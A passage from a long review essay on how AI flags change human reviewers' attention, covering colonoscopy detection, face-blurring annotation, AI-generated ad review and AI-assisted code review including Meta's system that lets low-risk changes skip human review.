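The trials also differ in ways that could explain their results. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any carelessness doctors picked up from using AI might fade after they stop, and because the last phase lasted for months, its average could hide a brief dip in detection at the start. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, which would have made them unlikely to become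 dependent on it.

The results also depend on which growths the studies counted. A doctor who inspects less carefully will probably miss the smallest growths first, and the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm. The Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas but no fewer advanced ones. Both results would make sense if AI had made doctors less likely to find small adenomas, which are the least dangerous, but no less likely to find larger ones.

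### Where endoscopists look

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people with varying experience watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with AI boxes and once without. Eye-tracking glasses recorded their gaze. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each, and the rest contained only false alarms.

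With AI, the median distance participants' eyes travelled over the screen fell from 249 to 233 cm. In videos without a polyp, it fell from 369 to 330 cm, about 11%. Troya and colleagues suggest that people kept their gaze still while they waited for a box to appear.

This saved effort without obviously worsening detection, since participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the AI. But the experiment was a weak test of detection because it left so little room for improvement or decline, and the researchers give no separate result for polyps that the AI failed to flag. Participants were no faster with the AI, although it typically flagged a polyp almost two seconds before they reacted. With the AI, they also mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six videos instead of four.

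Other evidence suggests that where endoscopists look affects what they find. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* reports that those who look more at the edges of the screen tend to find more polyps. They might simply be better endoscopists, but a randomised trial described in AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* tested this by guiding doctors' gaze towards the edges. The doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of examinations with guidance and 39.2% without it, in about the same time. An AI that draws the eyes away from the edges could therefore cause doctors to miss some adenomas, although guidance made no difference to the detection of advanced ones.

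Participants in Troya's experiment watched videos and didn't steer the colonoscope, so the experiment can't show whether AI changes what doctors bring into view. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* also includes 80 segments from live procedures, where the doctor has to steer and search at once.

### Measuring change with the AI off

Comparing people's unaided work before and after they use a tool shows whether the tool changed how they work on their own. Researchers took a similar approach with video annotators by withdrawing their AI. The comparison is most convincing when the same people work on similar material both times, and when another group that never had the tool shows what would have changed anyway.

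The unaided detection rate doesn't measure attention while the tool is on. An endoscopist might steer carelessly on days with AI and with her usual care on days without it, and her unaided rate would stay the same. Another might be careful with AI and lose interest without it. The detection rate with AI on doesn't measure attention either, because polyps she finds thanks to the flags can make up for others she never brings into view.

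In Norway, both groups took longer to withdraw the camera when the AI was on, which counts against the idea that they rushed. The register recorded usable times only for examinations without a biopsy or polyp removal, so those procedures don't explain the extra time, but inspecting false alarms might.

A more direct measure would be how much of the bowel wall each recording shows. At centres that switch AI on and off by date, as the Polish ones did, reviewers could score recordings from days with and without AI, with the boxes removed so that they couldn't tell which were which. Lower scores on AI days would show that doctors were exploring less of the bowel when the AI was on. To find out how many polyps they missed as a result, a second endoscopist could re-examine some patients straight away without AI and count the polyps in the areas the first had passed over.

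## High-recall and high-precision settings compared: face blurring and ad review

Most studies of radiologists and endoscopists compare one AI with no AI, so they can't separate the effect of high recall from the effect of having flags at all. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer gave one group of professional video annotators an AI tuned for high recall, a second group an AI tuned for high precision, and a third group no AI.

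The annotators drew boxes around faces to anonymise videos. A face left unmarked in a single frame can reveal who someone is, so a miss does much more harm than an unnecessary blur. The 36 videos showed indoor social activities and came from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. Each lasted 30 seconds (900 frames) and took up to about an hour to annotate.

### Rejecting a box or drawing one

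Both AIs used the same face detector, which gives each possible face a confidence score between 0 and 1. The high-precision AI kept only detections that scored at least 0.8, while the high-recall AI kept any that scored at least 0.01. Because such a low threshold produces a clutter of boxes, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring box where several overlapped. They also removed any face that the software had tracked for fewer than ten frames in a row. This removed some real faces, but annotators could box a face from scratch faster than they could fill the gaps between scattered boxes.

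The argument for high recall in face blurring is that a single missed face can take more work to fix than many false alarms. An annotator can reject a false box in two clicks. To add a missing face, she has to draw a box, follow the face through the video and correct the box whenever the person or the camera moves. The annotation tool fills in the frames between two boxes she has drawn, but only as if the face moved steadily in a straight line. False alarms can take longer to dismiss in programming, where people may need minutes to establish that a tool's comment on their code is wrong.

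### Less time and higher recall

The 78 annotators, 26 in each group, had an average of 21 months' experience. They were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by rushing. Those with an AI didn't know there were two versions of it. Each person annotated 24 videos over two to three weeks. The researchers later excluded one member of the group without AI for repeatedly doing bad work.

| | No AI | High-precision AI | High-recall AI |
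|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 after the annotators' work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Average time per video | 63 minutes | 55 minutes | 44 minutes |

The high-recall group started from worse boxes but reached the same final F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, in 20% less time than the high-precision group. Both AI groups were significantly faster than the group without AI.

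The time saved depended on how many faces there were to follow in the video. The three groups took about equally long when there was only about one, but the high-recall group was significantly faster than both others when there were two or more. The only effect size in the paper is for this dependence, a partial eta squared of 0.016. This is small, meaning that the dependence accounts for about 1.6% of the variation in times once the other factors are set aside. The overall saving of 11 minutes on a 55-minute job is large enough to matter to an employer.

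The paper plots each group's recall and precision but doesn't give the figures. According to its statistical tests, both AI groups had higher recall than the group without AI, and the high-recall group had the highest. Since the two AI groups' F1 scores were almost equal, the high-recall group's precision was probably slightly lower. That is a good trade-off for face blurring, because a leftover false box only blurs a patch of background. In videos with three or more faces, fewer of the high-recall group's results had poor recall.

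### Higher recall with a less careful search

The high-recall group let fewer faces through than the high-precision group, the opposite of what we would expect if high recall simply made people stop looking. Both groups also achieved higher recall than their AI had alone, so some annotators with the high-recall AI must have found faces it had missed and marked them.

They may still have searched less carefully than the others. The formula for team recall shows that a large enough rise in the tool's own recall can hide such a loss. It would also be unfair to compare the groups by the share of their own AI's misses that they found, because the faces missed at the lower threshold are probably harder to see. A better test would compare how many faces each group, including the one without AI, found among those that neither AI had boxed.

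The 11 minutes saved could have come from drawing fewer boxes or from looking less, so the completion times don't settle the question. The researchers also discarded 420 of 2,780 completion times as unreliable, mostly blaming a timer that could keep running or restart. They removed every time under six minutes, the least they thought anyone needed to check every frame. An annotator who skipped frames could also have finished that fast, so this rule may have removed some evidence of neglect.

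The two AIs differed in their tidying software as well as their thresholds, since the researchers designed the software for the high-recall AI and used a standard program for the other. They also built the list of correct faces from the participants' annotations, which an expert then reviewed. A face that almost everyone overlooked could be missing from that list, and overlooking it would then not lower anyone's recall.

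The task made neglect less likely than in a hospital, because the instructions required annotators to check every frame and faces are common and easy to recognise without training. Annotators can tell at once when a face has no box. Cancers in screening are far rarer and harder to recognise. So the experiment counts against the simple claim that high recall causes neglect, but it doesn't show what people would do with rare and subtle problems that they could skip unnoticed.

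### After the AI was removed

All three groups then annotated another 12 videos without AI. The former high-recall group took about as long as the group that had never had AI. The former high-precision group was slower on hard videos, mainly because of its less experienced members. This suggests that working with the high-precision AI had a negative training effect.

Lack of practice doesn't obviously explain why the novices in the high-precision group were slower. The high-recall AI left fewer faces to mark by hand, so its users should have had less practice, yet they weren't slower. The researchers hadn't measured anyone's speed before the experiment, so the novices in the high-precision group may have been slower to begin with.

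After the AI was removed, both groups that had used it produced more videos with low recall than the group that had never had it. The difference was clearest in the former high-recall group's work on hard videos, and again came mostly from novices. High-recall assistance may therefore have left some novices less thorough, even if it didn't slow them down.

### Where users can skip the rest

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals who search sleep recordings for arousals, brief disturbances that show up in brain activity. The researchers set their AI's threshold with the F2 score, which gives more weight to recall than to precision, because they expected clinicians to deal with the false alarms. One of the eight checked only the parts of the recording that the AI had highlighted.

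We can't tell from one person at one setting whether high recall caused the skipping. But arousals are subtle, experts often disagree about them, and a sleep recording is long, so skipping is more tempting and harder to notice than in face annotation. Kraft and colleagues found that the professionals did better with AI than without it, measured against the clinical standard used to train the AI. That comparison favours anyone who follows the AI closely, because the AI had learned to reproduce the same standard.

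*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about the effort that corrections take. The agent searches databases and the web for evidence that medical researchers' work has had practical benefits. Staff can accept, edit or reject each finding, and add any the agent missed. Adding findings takes the most effort, so the designers tuned the agent for recall to make this rarely necessary.

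Two members of staff reviewed 507 findings about ten researchers, and both accepted or edited 82% of them. They added none of their own, which could mean that the agent had missed very little or that nobody had looked for more. The reviewers took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, or about 19 seconds per finding, and they had to open the source of each one, so they had little time to search for anything else.

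When missed items take a lot of work to add, designers have a reason to favour recall, but users also have a reason not to add them. In *Bias in the Loop*, people reported fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. An annotator who has to draw a box around a face by hand, or a staff member who has to search the web for a missing policy document, could respond in the same way.

### A tool that flags most of the material

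*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anoki reviews AI-generated product advertisements. Anoki's software turns a product's listing and photos into a 15-second video with four or five scenes. The product in the video often differs from the real one. For example, a pair of pants might have an extra pocket, or a label might turn into gibberish. AI models, which the company calls "judges", flag suspected problems. A human reviewer then accepts or rejects each flag and adds any problems the judges missed.

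The researchers tested the judge that checks the product's appearance on 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing the judge's flags. The product was wrong in 29 of them. The researchers also calculated what the judge would have flagged at higher thresholds.

| | Setting in use | Higher threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes flagged | 56 | 21 | 8 |
| Defective scenes caught (of 29) | 26 | 15 | 7 |
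| Recall | 90% | 52% | 24% |
| Precision | 46% | 71% | 88% |
| Defective scenes among those left unflagged | 3 of 64 | 14 of 99 | 22 of 112 |

Agarwaal and colleagues chose the high-recall setting because a missed defect can reach customers, while a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click. But if the reviewer mistakes a false flag for a real defect, the company may repair a good scene or throw away a good advertisement. The company rejects an advertisement if even one scene shows a wrong product, and under this rule alone it would have rejected 117 of the 120 advertisements in its main review round.

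Reviewers never worked with the higher thresholds, so the study can't show whether the high-recall setting changed how they searched. It does show what happened when the researchers hid the flags.

### The same advertisements with flags shown and hidden

Five of the company's reviewers reviewed the 120 advertisements (562 scenes) with the flags on screen. Two people then reviewed 60 of these advertisements with all flags hidden. One was new to the advertisements, and the other had reviewed the same 60 with flags about two weeks earlier.

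When the flags were visible, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the 280 scenes. Some advertisements had only one reviewer, whose answer counted as the majority. When the flags were hidden, the two reviewers marked an average of 26%. The newcomer marked 33% and the returning reviewer marked 19%. The returning reviewer had marked 57% of the same scenes when the flags were visible.

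Comparing the same work with flags shown and hidden measures how much the flags influence people's answers. The returning reviewer is the most useful case because differences in strictness between people can't explain the drop from 57% to 19%. The order might have contributed, since all the work without flags came second. Remembering the earlier flags should have led to more marks in the second round, but boredom with familiar advertisements could have led to fewer. An experiment with more reviewers, half of whom started with the flags hidden, would separate the effect of the flags from the effect of the order.

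The total also mixes scenes that the judge flagged with scenes it did not flag, but we can estimate the two separately from the published percentages.

| Share of scenes marked as having a wrong product | Flagged scenes (about 190) | Unflagged scenes (about 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, flags shown | 82% | 7% |
| Newcomer, flags hidden | 36% | 27% |
| Returning reviewer, flags hidden | 26% | 4% |

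Nearly all the extra marks were on scenes that the judge had flagged. The flags may have helped reviewers see real defects, reviewers may have copied the flags without checking them properly, or they may have looked less at the unflagged scenes. More than one of these explanations may be true.

### Seeing more defects or copying flags

Several results suggest that the flags helped reviewers see defects. Each flag about the product gives the time and place of the suspected defect and the catalogue photo that contradicts it, so a reviewer knows what to compare. Reviewers accepted 90% of the flags about garbled text but only 61% of those about a wrong shape, colour, logo or marking. They rejected 153 of the 187 flags about mispronounced words. Reviewers who accepted everything on the screen would not have produced these differences.

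Extra time did not make up for the missing flags. In reviews with flags hidden that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median for reviews with flags, people marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority who saw flags on the same advertisements.

Reviewers accepted 75% of the flags about the product, although only 46% of the flagged scenes in the earlier test were defective. This looks like over-trust, but Agarwaal and colleagues point out that the advertisements in the review round may have contained more defects, which would make more of the flags correct. The judge flagged 70% of the scenes in that round, compared with 47% in the test.

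How much copying this implies depends on why the judge raised more flags. If it caught the same share of defective scenes as in the test and wrongly flagged the same share of good ones, a 70% flag rate would mean that about 65% of all scenes were defective, as were about 84% of flagged scenes. Accepting 75% of flags would then be slightly too strict, and the reviewers without flags would have missed more than half of the defects. If instead only 24% of scenes were defective, as in the test, and the judge had become less precise, at most about a third of flagged scenes would be defective, and reviewers would have accepted many false alarms.

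The advertisements in the review round had no correct answers recorded by someone who hadn't seen the flags, so the data can't show which of these cases occurred. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore say they cannot tell how many of the additional marks were right or how much of the acceptance was over-trust. Comparing people's decisions with the flags shown and hidden measures how much the flags changed those decisions, but judging whether the changes were for the better requires a separate set of correct answers.

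### Did reviewers neglect the unflagged scenes?

The evidence that reviewers neglected unflagged scenes is mixed. The newcomer marked 27% of these scenes with flags hidden, while the majority marked 7% with flags shown, which is the pattern we would expect if there was neglect. But the returning reviewer marked only 4% with flags hidden, so the newcomer may have been stricter or made more mistakes. The 7% is also low partly because a scene counted only if a majority agreed on it.

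Reviewers rarely agreed on problems in unflagged scenes, even when the flags were visible. Among the scenes that more than one person reviewed, reviewers marked a product problem in 29 unflagged scenes, and in 26 of those only one reviewer marked a problem. They marked a problem in 260 flagged scenes, and in only 30 of those was it a single reviewer.

Reviewers may have agreed on flagged scenes because defects are hard to spot until someone points them out. Several may also have simply accepted the same suggestion, which would make their agreement partly an illusion. Most reviewers may have overlooked the 26 problems in unflagged scenes because the flags led them to stop searching there. The lone reviewers who reported those problems may also have been wrong, in which case there was nothing for the others to find.

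The two reviewers who worked with flags hidden agreed only slightly better than chance about the product. Their published agreement score implies that about three quarters of the scenes either of them marked were marked by only one. Lone marks were therefore common even without flags to draw attention away. The 26 of 29 is only a little higher, so it is weak evidence that the flags caused neglect.

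To test for neglect directly, the researchers would need people to judge unflagged problems known to be real, both with and without the tool, as some of the mammography studies did.

### Fading attention without flags

Working without flags, the returning reviewer marked fewer scenes over time: 25% in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20. The median time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With flags, the same person had marked 61%, 50% and 59% of scenes in the same three sets. The majority who saw flags marked 56%, 54% and 62%, so the later advertisements were not obviously better.

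This resembles the vigilance decrement and suggests that flags might keep tired reviewers working. But the newcomer's marks held steady at 31%, 37% and 30% without flags, even though this reviewer also became faster. The researchers added the analysis after seeing the results, and it shows a decline in only one of two people. A steady rate of marks also doesn't prove steady attention, because a reviewer who has lost interest can keep accepting flags at the same rate without looking at anything else.

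### Asking about what the judge left unflagged

The company requires its reviewers to play nearly all of an advertisement before submitting a review, and the review page asks about every aspect of it, including those that the judges have passed. Reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews, and in 60 of these the script judge had raised no flag. If the page had asked only about flagged aspects, it would not have asked about the script in those 60 reviews.

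The script results also show that people can find unflagged problems while flags about other things are on the screen. The judge flagged seven of the 280 lines of narration in the 60 advertisements, yet at least one reviewer marked about 42. In the round with flags, reviewers spent a median of 65 seconds on the script question, compared with 43 seconds for the newcomer who worked without them. These were different people, but there is no sign in the times that flags on the pictures stopped anyone from reading the script.

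A question that appears every time makes a reviewer answer, although she can still click "good" without reading anything. The answers also help the company decide when it can safely stop asking. The sound judge flagged none of the 120 advertisements. The company made the sound question optional only after people had answered it in 278 reviews and reported a problem in two of them.

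## Code review that starts from an AI's comments

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it is added to the shared software, and comments on bugs, confusing passages and missing documentation. The author fixes these problems or explains why they don't need fixing, and the change goes in once the reviewer approves it. Many teams now have an AI comment first, so the human reviewer starts with code that already has flags on it. A bug is harder to spot than a face with no box around it, because the bug may be visible only to someone who knows how several parts of the code work together.

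### Starting from GPT-4's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience to review small programs in Java or Python. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs, including duplicated code, documentation that didn't match the code, and logic errors. One program, for example, used base 8 instead of 16 to convert to hexadecimal. The researchers avoided bugs that would crash a program, since anyone who ran it would notice.

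The developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked without AI. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review but presented it as the work of an AI. Developers with a starting review could keep, reword or delete its comments and add their own.

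| | No AI | GPT-4's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the starting review | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
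| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported the same share of the planted issues as those who worked alone. They reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other suggestions an average of 1.6. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. Even the complete and correct review saved no time, probably because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

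The 50% is disappointing because GPT-4 had already found 42% of the planted issues. By the formula for team recall, the developers found only about 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.14 ≈ 0.50). If they had found half of those, as people working alone did with all the planted issues, they would have reached 71%. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median.

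Tufano and colleagues favour neglect as the explanation, but the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been hard for people to find. Suppose people working alone find everything GPT-4 finds, plus another 8% of the issues. Giving them GPT-4's review would then leave them at 50%, however carefully they searched. To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to check how often the developers without AI found the issues GPT-4 missed.

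The experiment was also too small to rule out a real benefit or loss. Its regression gives almost the same odds of finding a planted issue with GPT-4's review as without AI, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double.

### Fewer lines with comments

The location of the comments is better evidence of neglect. A typical review covered about as many lines with AI as without it, but developers without AI tended to comment on different lines, while those with AI tended to comment on the same ones. In one Java program, three developers without AI raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three developers with GPT-4's review raised three.

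Some of this overlap was inevitable, because everyone who reviewed a program in the second condition received the same comments from GPT-4 and kept most of them. But that can't explain why the total fell from 484 lines to 371. If the developers had kept GPT-4's comments and also commented wherever they would have alone, the total would have risen, so they must have raised fewer points of their own elsewhere. They may have read the rest of the code less carefully, or read it and decided that the review was already long enough.

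A second reviewer is useful mainly for noticing what the first missed, so a team that assigns two reviewers to a change loses some of the benefit if both start from the same AI comments.

This narrowing occurred with a tool that missed more than half of the planted issues, so developers had little reason to skip the code it didn't flag. If they did neglect that code, they could have overestimated the tool's recall, since nobody told them what it had missed and they had little time to find out. But the result also fits the idea that a list of flags draws people's attention away from everything else, regardless of how good the list is.

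The third condition also gives no evidence that higher recall makes people search less. Developers who received every planted issue commented on more distinct lines in total than those who received GPT-4's review. They also added an average of 5.6 issues to the four they were given. Developers without AI reported an average of 7.7 issues, about two of them planted and 5.7 not, so the complete list doesn't seem to have stopped people from finding other problems. GPT-4's list was about twice as long, with 8.8 issues on average, and developers added 4.7 to the ones they kept. The length of a list might matter more than its recall, but these are small differences between groups of 24 reviews. GPT-4 may also have listed some issues that developers would otherwise have added.

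The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, short enough for a developer to read in one sitting. A real change may span dozens of files, which makes skipping code more tempting. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a developer who reads code carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comments.

People also read code unevenly without AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 programmers and students were more likely to find a bug if it was in one of the first files they inspected. To measure how much of the unevenness comes from an AI's flags, a study therefore needs a group that reviews code without AI, as Tufano and colleagues' study had.

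### Why OpenAI chose precision

Tufano and colleagues gave GPT-4 a one-line request for a detailed review, and it produced many comments of little importance. OpenAI trained its own code reviewer to be more selective. Trębacz and colleagues judge each possible comment by this formula:

value of a comment = P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and C(saved) is the harm the programmer avoids by fixing the problem. C(verification) is the effort of checking whether the comment is right. The programmer spends this effort either way, so it isn't multiplied by a probability. P(incorrect) is the probability that the comment is wrong, and C(false alarm) is the further harm a wrong comment does, for example if the programmer changes code that was fine.

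Suppose a bug would take up two hours later, a comment about it takes 15 minutes to check, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing another ten minutes. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 19% chance of being right. If it takes an hour to check, the chance must be at least 54%. Some comments take that long. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said that she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of work that it was right.

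Checking a review comment takes more effort than rejecting a false box, which the face-blurring AI's annotators could do in two clicks. This explains why OpenAI made the opposite choice from that AI's designers. The formula also excludes some correct comments. For example, reading that a code comment in someone's private research notebook has a typo can take more effort than the correction is worth.

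The formula values each comment separately and ignores how a comment affects the way people read the rest of the code. A withheld comment counts as zero. But if programmers take the tool's silence as approval, a bug that the tool withheld a comment about is more likely to get through review than it would be without the tool. A designer who expects people to rely on silence therefore has a reason to lower the threshold for commenting on serious bugs.

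### Signs of reliance at OpenAI

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that programmers change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for changes written by people and 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. These figures measure compliance rather than precision, because a programmer can postpone acting on a correct comment or follow a wrong one. They also leave out the 64% of Codex-written changes on which the reviewer made no comment.

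In her talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to take a clean review as a guarantee that code is safe to deploy. Her team monitors how often issues remain "unavoided" (probably a slip in the transcript for "unaddressed") as a proxy for the size of the problem, and she said it was "not that prominent now".

If so, the proxy counts problems that the tool flagged and nobody fixed. It would be a poor measure of reliance on silence, because a team that fixed every flagged problem and read nothing else would get a perfect score. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer approved changes now need a bug fix later, which is a more useful sign. It suggests that the whole arrangement works better than before, but it isn't evidence that people still read the unflagged code.

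### Permission to skip at Meta

Meta has gone further and officially lets some changes skip human review. Its system, RADAR, decides which ones. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI, and that people were reviewing a shrinking share of them within 24 hours.

A machine-learning model first predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For AI-written changes, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if they come from an automated task with a good safety record. An AI reviewer then reads the code and must have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 that every part is safe. Fixed rules exclude sensitive material, such as code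 that falls under US financial-reporting law.

A change written by a person can be merged immediately if it passes these checks, and a human reviews it afterwards. If it also passes stricter checks, nobody has to review it. AI-written changes that pass are merged after a delay, during which a person can reject them. Some mechanical edits skip even the AI reviewer, because engineers have already approved the program that makes them.

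RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 of them into the software. RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and programmers later reversed them at one-third the rate.

These ratios don't show that skipping human review is harmless, because RADAR selects changes that look safe. Those changes would probably have caused fewer incidents than others even with a human reviewer. To illustrate the risk model, Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. Selection could therefore explain much of the difference.

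The researchers also report no loss of safety after Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, although other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that human review would not have caught them. If the experts are right, the break-even rule's term for the chance of finding the problem was close to zero for these changes, and reading them would have wasted time.

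Meta could test this by sending a random sample of qualifying changes to human reviewers anyway and comparing the results. It would also have to count smaller problems, since a bug that someone quietly fixes doesn't count as a reversal or an incident. Without human review, programmers would also learn less about each other's code, which incident rates don't measure.

Meta can tell from its records which changes nobody has read, so it can tighten the rules if those changes start to cause problems. A company has no such record of what its reviewers skip without permission.

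### How much current AI reviewers miss

Newer models catch far more bugs than reviewers could expect from a model in 2024. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half before the change went in, and developers had discovered the other half later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original changes without telling them there was a bug to find.

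Within its first five comments, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. About five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% of all the bugs.

The AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from one company's private code. This was partly because more of the bugs couldn't be seen in the changed lines, and finding them required knowledge of the project or of other files. The AIs also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes meant to fix another bug. A programmer who trusts the tool's silence after a month of small changes could therefore miss a bug in a large one.

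These recall figures cover only bugs that people eventually found. Asking for a more comprehensive review raised the share of these bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol found in its first five comments from 65.6% to 71.3%, and raised its average number of comments from 2.7 to 3.9. The same request raised Claude Opus 5's average from 5.8 comments to 9.3 but barely changed its recall in the first five. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show how much of a programmer's time the additional comments would waste.

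Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, assuming people still catch everything they caught before they had the AI. If people check only the AI's comments and ignore the unflagged code, the total is at most 71.9%, about ten percentage points lower but still well above the 50% that people caught alone. This would particularly increase the chance of missing code that would be hard to maintain, because human reviewers were better than the AIs at noticing it.

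Recall can be much lower for other material in the same change. Many projects now contain plain-language instruction files that tell AI coding agents how to behave. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) compiled 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files, and tested whether three AI reviewers would raise them too. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. They tended to miss false statements, outdated instructions and unnecessary rules. The test didn't include Claude Opus 5, and an AI got no credit for a valid concern that wasn't on the list.

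In 69% of cases, a change to an instruction file is part of a larger change that usually includes code. A programmer who has learned to trust the AI's silence about code might also trust its silence about the instruction file, where it means almost nothing. In the researchers' sample of 2,870 changes, more than 70% of the edits to instruction files received no substantive review from a person or an AI.

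### Before, during or after the human review

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted her own, as in second reading in radiology. They expect this to save no time, and they didn't test the approach.

Reviewing before seeing the AI's comments suits code review better than radiology in one respect. Radiologists using the older mammography software sometimes dropped a suspicion when the software hadn't marked the area. A code reviewer who submits her comments first leaves a record of them, so her colleagues would be able to see if she withdrew one.

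Another option is to let the reviewer decide when to consult the AI. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar. Each reviewed two real code changes, one with an AI that began with a summary and a list of possible concerns, and one with an AI that only answered questions. The researchers designed the second version partly to avoid the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues had observed.

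Participants generally preferred to have the AI go first, especially when a change was large or the code was unfamiliar. In unfamiliar code, people are also least able to notice what the AI has missed. The study collected opinions and didn't count bugs, so it can't show whether people searched more thoroughly when the AI waited for questions. The mammogram experiments in which people had to request the software's marks give some reason to doubt that they did.

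The AI can also give its comments to the author before anyone else sees the change. OpenAI's programmers can run their reviewer this way, and participants at WirelessCar suggested it too. The author fixes what the AI found, and the human reviewer then reads the code without flags directing her attention. But she may know that the AI has already checked it, and she finds fewer bugs per hour because the easy ones are gone. Both could lead her to read less carefully, even though any remaining bugs are ones the AI missed or the author didn't fix.

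### Editor logs and gaze records

Studying these choices requires a better measure of attention than the location of comments, and editing software can easily provide one. Tufano and colleagues measured time with an add-on called Tako, which logs when a developer opens, closes, edits or switches between files. They discarded 13 of the 72 measurements as obvious errors.

Such a log could also reveal skipping in a large change. If the AI comments on four of twelve files and the reviewer never opens the other eight, she can't have read them in the editor. Opening a file is weaker evidence that she read it, because it can be open on the screen while she reads something else. Logs of opened files also don't record which lines a reviewer reads, so they couldn't have shown which parts of each small program Tufano's developers read.

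In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues used eye tracking to record which lines 32 software practitioners looked at as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but highlighted labels presented some passages as AI-generated. Each passage had a label for some participants and none for others, so the researchers could compare how people read the same lines with and without the label.

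Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had a label, by about five seconds (33%) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. The label didn't change the length of their saccades, the jumps that the eyes make between fixations. Short jumps suggest reading line by line, and long ones suggest skimming. Some participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the measurements showed only that they had looked at it for longer.

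The label marked who had supposedly written the code rather than a suspected problem, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about flags. The additional time may also have come from using the request that had supposedly produced the code, which each label included. Fourteen participants used the request in their review, some by looking back and forth between it and the code. The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them participants found, so it is unclear whether the additional time helped. Comparing the same passages with and without labels also doesn't show whether the additional time came at the expense of unlabelled code, which is the more important question for flags.

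Eye trackers are impractical for most workplaces, but a webcam may eventually be enough. *GazeAide* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that estimates which lines of code a programmer is looking at and records each visit and its length. It can also fade code the programmer has already viewed, which would make the rest stand out. The researchers have not yet tested how accurately it identifies individual lines during normal reading, and they caution that visits "estimate exposure, not fixations or understanding".

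An AI reviewer can open the file that contains a bug and still miss the bug. In the bug benchmark by Yang and colleagues, logs show that the leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews. They commented on that file in 80.2% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

A gaze record is therefore most informative when researchers know where the bugs are. They could plant bugs in lines the AI doesn't comment on, then have programmers review the code with or without the AI's comments. The gaze record would then distinguish search errors from decision errors, as it does for missed cancers.

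## Airport X-ray screening and planted test images

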